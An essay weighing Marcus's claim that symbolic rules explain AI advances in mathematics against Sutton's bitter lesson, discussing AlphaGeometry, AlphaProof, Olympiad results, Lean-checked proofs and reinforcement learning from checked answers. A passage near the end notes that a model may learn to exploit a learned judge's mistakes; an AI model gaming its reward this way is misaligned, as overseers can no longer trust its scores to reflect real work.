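Marcus attributes the progress in mathematics and programming to programs that can check the answers. People wrote the rules in those programs, as well as the programming languages that models use and the rules of the games that models play. Supporters of rules and supporters of statistical methods can therefore both claim these systems as successes for their approach, because the systems combine rules with a network trained on data.

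### Whose success is it?

Claude Code is Anthropic's program for writing software with a language model. After its source code leaked, Marcus argued in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026) that the program owes its success to classical symbolic methods, not scaling. He pointed to one file of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points and conditions nested up to 12 levels deep. He also counts AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof and any model that runs code as hybrids, because code performs an important part of the task.

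The leak shows that Claude Code contains many rules, but not that the rules explain its success. Marcus himself calls the symbolic part "a mess". Nothing in his description suggests that the file contains knowledge of tax law, for instance, yet Claude Code can write a program that calculates tax.

Supporters of learning make much the same reply. In November 2025, in the feature that Scientific American reprinted, Sutton told Nature that "the bitter lesson still applies to today's AI". In his essay, he objected to building in what people know about each subject, and a programming language isn't tied to one subject. Search doesn't clearly belong to either side, since Newell and Simon relied on it and Sutton recommends it.

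To separate the two readings, we can ask which rules people supplied, who wrote them, and whether they are used in training, in finding an answer or in checking it. A calculator does a student's job if the student uses it to work out the sums in an exam, but not if the student uses it to check practice sums at home or an examiner uses it to mark the paper.

### AlphaGeometry

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, used rules at all three stages. People had written rules of geometry into its deduction engine, such as the rule that two triangles are congruent if their sides match. The engine applied these rules to the facts of a problem until nothing new followed. This is often not enough for an Olympiad problem, because many proofs need a point or line missing from the original diagram. There are endless points one could add, so a language model suggested which to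 try.

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, by Trinh and colleagues, illustrates this with the task of proving that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC where AB = AC.

1. The engine deduces what it can from AB = AC, but does not reach the goal.
2. The language model suggests adding D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine finds that AB = AC, that BD = CD, and that triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD. The triangles are therefore congruent, and the angles at B and C are equal.

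In a harder problem, the engine might still fail, and the model would then suggest another point.

The engine also produced the training data. The researchers generated random diagrams, had the engine deduce everything it could, and traced each conclusion back to the points its proof used. If a proof used a point that wasn't needed to state the problem, that point became an example of a useful addition. The method produced 100 million theorems with proofs, none taken from people, and about 9 million of the proofs included such a point.

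Trinh and colleagues tested the parts separately on 30 Olympiad problems.

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with hand-written advice on adding points | 18 |
| Engine with the language model | 25 |

An average gold medallist would have solved about 26 problems. Marcus's reading fits AlphaGeometry well, because the engine solved nearly half the problems alone and made every deduction in the rest. But the learned suggestions helped almost three times as much as the hand-written advice, so learning replaced the part of the work people had found hardest to put into rules.

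### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in July 2024, used the proof checker Lean instead of an engine for geometry. Suppose the goal is to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. The network might propose considering even and odd n separately, and Lean would return two smaller goals. For even n, the network can write n as 2k, which makes the expression 4k² + 2k, or 2(2k² + k). Lean accepts this and removes the goal. If a proposed step is invalid, Lean returns an error and the search tries another branch. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

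A language model first translated a large collection of problems from ordinary language into millions of Lean statements, and AlphaProof trained by trying to prove or disprove them. Whenever Lean accepted an attempt, training made the network more likely to propose similar steps. Even mistranslated problems were usable, since they were still precise statements. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variations of each problem and trained on those before trying the original again.

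At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a new version of AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

AlphaProof also used rules at all three stages, but they were much more general. Lean's logic applies to all of mathematics, and its developers did not write it to solve Olympiad problems. But Lean's library contains many theorems that people had proved and entered, so AlphaProof still had a good deal of human mathematics to use.

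### The Olympiad in ordinary language

In 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six Olympiad problems. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' time limits, and people marked the proofs. Rules that could verify a step therefore played no part in finding or checking the answers, though they may have been used in training.

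Today Headline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad* questions whether the models' results can be compared with students'. Models often produce several solutions and submit the one they rate best, and the Olympiad's president said it could not validate how much computing or human help the companies had used. These are good reasons not to treat the models as ordinary contestants, but choosing among several attempts doesn't require anyone to write rules of mathematics. Google did supply human knowledge in another form, by giving its model a collection of good solutions and some general advice on Olympiad problems.

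Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, also solved five of the six problems but wrote its proofs in Lean. None of the three systems solved the last problem. They differed in too many ways for a precise comparison, but the two that worked in English did as well as the one that used Lean's proof checker.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proved that it can, even if the outside force on the fluid is smooth. About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked together as agents and found the argument in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, so Lean verified the argument after the agents had found it. The agents could run code and read saved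 web pages while they worked, but OpenAI does not report how much the code contributed.

People influenced the search in other ways. OpenAI's staff asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. After nearly 100 agents solved a similar problem for fluids without friction, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used the coding tool Codex to combine the groups' most useful ideas and pass them on.

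The proof relies more on the work of two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they had developed a way to combine infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. For the frictionless equations, their method had required an outside force that was not smooth. The remaining task was to make such a combination work with a smooth force.

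This knowledge came from human research, but nobody had turned it into rules for a program. Marcus leaves it out of his reading because he is looking for rules. The knowledge gives more support to Sutton's worry that language models start from what people have already discovered.

### VP ≠ VNP

For a 2-by-2 table of numbers with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 table, each is a sum of more than six billion products. Gaussian elimination finds the determinant with fewer than a thousand multiplications and divisions, but nobody knew a comparable shortcut for the permanent. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that there isn't one.

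Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture on November 23, 2026. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, an internal Claude model found Anthropic's 70-page proof. Two separately written programs, Lean and nanoda, checked a formal version of it. Anthropic released the proof before any mathematician had checked it by hand, so the first readers' confidence in it depended on these programs.

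A proof checker can't confirm that a formal statement means what its writers intended. If somebody had mistakenly defined the permanent with the determinant's minus signs, Lean could have accepted a valid proof about the wrong quantity. People still have to read the definitions, though this takes much less work than reading the whole proof.

The computer scientist Henry Yuen relied on Lean in the same way for an earlier AI proof, which settled a problem he had worked on. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumes the proof is correct, partly because it has a Lean version, but expects to need time to understand it.

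### The Jacobian counterexample

Some answers are so easy to check that they hardly need a proof checker. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which move each point of a space using formulas built by adding and multiplying. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches the space near each point. The conjecture is that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can move every point back.

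In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with Claude Fable 5. If u stands for 1 + xy, the map sends (x, y, z) to a point with these coordinates:

u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)

y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. For the second point, u = −1/2, so the first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two are 0. A slightly longer calculation gives a Jacobian determinant of −2 everywhere.

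A student can check in an afternoon that the map is a counterexample, but finding the map was much harder. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calculates that 1,329 coefficients of the determinant have to be zero for a map of this kind. The map's three polynomials have 120 coefficients each, so there are only 360 numbers to choose. Tao therefore thinks that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. A proof can be harder to check than this counterexample, and a wrong one can mislead experts for years. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* reports that well-known mathematicians had claimed to prove the conjecture, but their proofs contained subtle errors.

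### How often the checker is needed

If Lean were rejecting most of what these models produced, more of their success would be due to Lean. A release by OpenAI in October 2026 gives some idea of how often the models are right. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company gave a model about 4,000 problems, mostly with one general prompt, and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. If each group counts as one problem, the model solved about one in eleven. OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts, all from a set without Lean proofs.

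The model was evidently right far more often than a random search would be, and it could produce correct proofs without a formal version of each. People may still find more errors in the manuscripts without Lean proofs. We also don't know how many faulty arguments OpenAI or the model rejected before publication.

The order of work was similar in August, when OpenAI published ten results from an early version of Astra. According to its announcement, which appears in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people used it to write them up, and it then translated them into Lean. Finding all ten took about $2,000 of computation at an earlier model's prices.

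Translating a proof into Lean is hard because Lean requires even the steps that human authors skip as obvious. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude translated the theorem's known proof in 11 days, which people had expected to take years. The checker supplies the rules of logic, but the learned model now writes most of the text that the checker examines.

### Checkable answers as training

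A model that doesn't use a checker to find an answer may still have learned from one. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek described training a model with rewards from rule-based checks of its answers and code. Nobody supplied worked solutions at this stage. One version of the model improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition.

Suppose the model tries a problem 16 times and gets it right four times. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. The correct attempts are 0.75 above average and the others 0.25 below, so the training program makes the model more likely to produce the text of the correct attempts and less likely to produce the text of the others. If all 16 attempts fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A check is therefore useful only if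 the model can already succeed sometimes, which is one reason AlphaProof generated variations on hard problems.

These rules determine whether an answer is correct, but not how to find it. Supporters of learning can fairly say that the model discovered its methods itself, and supporters of hybrids can fairly reply that it needed a rule-based check to do so. The check can also reward a lucky guess because it covers only the final answer, a problem Lean avoids by checking every step.

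### Chess with and without search

Chess shows how rules can matter in training even if a system hardly uses them to find its answers. Stockfish, the strongest chess program, searches through legal moves and uses a small neural network to judge positions. Its developers once wrote those judgements by hand, but they had removed that version by early 2024. The search is still explicit, so Stockfish is a hybrid by almost any definition.

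Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to play without search, as they describe in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024). They had Stockfish evaluate the moves in positions from 10 million games, which gave about 15 billion training examples. The network learned to predict the evaluations. To choose a move, it scored each legal move in the current position and played the best one, without looking ahead. It reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, which is grandmaster level. (In positions that were clearly won, the team sometimes let Stockfish choose the move, because the network could drift between different ways of winning.)

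The network had learned much of what Stockfish's search finds, but it learned this from the results of that search, and it was still weaker than Stockfish. Someone who looked only at how it chose its moves would not see how much it depended on rules.

### Subjects without a quick check

In November 2026 Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and members of the Lean community verified the proof. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Many subjects have no definite test. Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* argues that developers can train the kind of intelligence needed to find a cube root, but not the kind needed to work out how to live a good life.

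Science lies somewhere in between, because scientists can often check an idea against nature, but the check may take a very long time. In the third century BC, Aristarchus proposed that the earth goes round the sun. According to the introduction to Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Michael Nielsen*, ancient Athenians dismissed the idea because it implied that the stars should appear to shift during the year. The stars do appear to shift, but nobody measured it until 1838. A training program that rewarded only quickly confirmed ideas would have taught a model to reject Aristarchus's proposal.

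The evidence on whether gains from checkable subjects carry over to others is mixed. Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) and found that most of those that had become good at mathematics had not improved similarly in other subjects. When they trained one model on mathematics alone in different ways, reinforcement learning produced gains that carried over well, while training on worked solutions often made the model forget other abilities. This favours learning from checked answers, but most of the tests in other subjects also had definite scores, so the result is weaker evidence about tasks such as judging an apology or a business plan.

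A learned judge can sometimes replace a rule-based check. After the 2025 Olympiad, Alexander Wei of OpenAI said that long proofs in English are hard to verify, and that progress on them required going beyond rewards based on a clear-cut check. DeepSeek later trained one model to grade such proofs, starting from experts' grades, and used its grades to reward another model for writing them. The resulting system, DeepSeekMath-V2, reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 problems. But experts agree much more about proofs than about essays. A model may also learn to exploit a judge's mistakes, which DeepSeek cited as a reason for using rules instead of a learned judge in its earlier work.

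The steep rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index is better evidence of progress on tasks where people judge the results. The rise doesn't show that the gains carried over from mathematics, because developers may also have trained models on similar office work.

### A comparison that would decide the credit

Researchers could easily test Marcus's claim about Claude Code with two experiments. In the first, they would keep all its rules but replace the current language model with one from two years earlier. If the older model did nearly as well as the current one, most of the product's success would be due to the rules. In the second, they would run the current model in a loop that only lets it read files and run commands. Results close to the full product's would suggest that most of the success comes from the learned model.

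For mathematics, researchers would need three versions of one model and a set of new problems. The first would have Lean and code while it worked, and the second would have neither. The third would also have neither, and its rewards in training would have come only from people's grades, not from rules. The same checker would then assess the proofs from all three. The October release and the 2025 Olympiad suggest that the second version would do fairly well. Nobody has published a comparable result for the third with a leading model. A large drop in its performance would considerably strengthen the case for rules that recognise a correct answer, but not for rules that describe each subject.

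The comparison should also count the work people do for each new subject. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus praises a hybrid that used nearly a hundred times less energy than learned models on a planning task, but admits that its makers had built it for that purpose. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) recommends hybrids particularly for work that requires structured knowledge, explanations and trust. A fair trial would test both kinds of system on ten unfamiliar subjects, such as scheduling hospital staff or planning repairs to a railway, and record the results, the energy used and the hours of expert work. Sutton's objection would still apply if the hybrids did better only after experts had spent weeks writing rules for each subject, but a single general hybrid that did better without that work would be the system Marcus says he wants.
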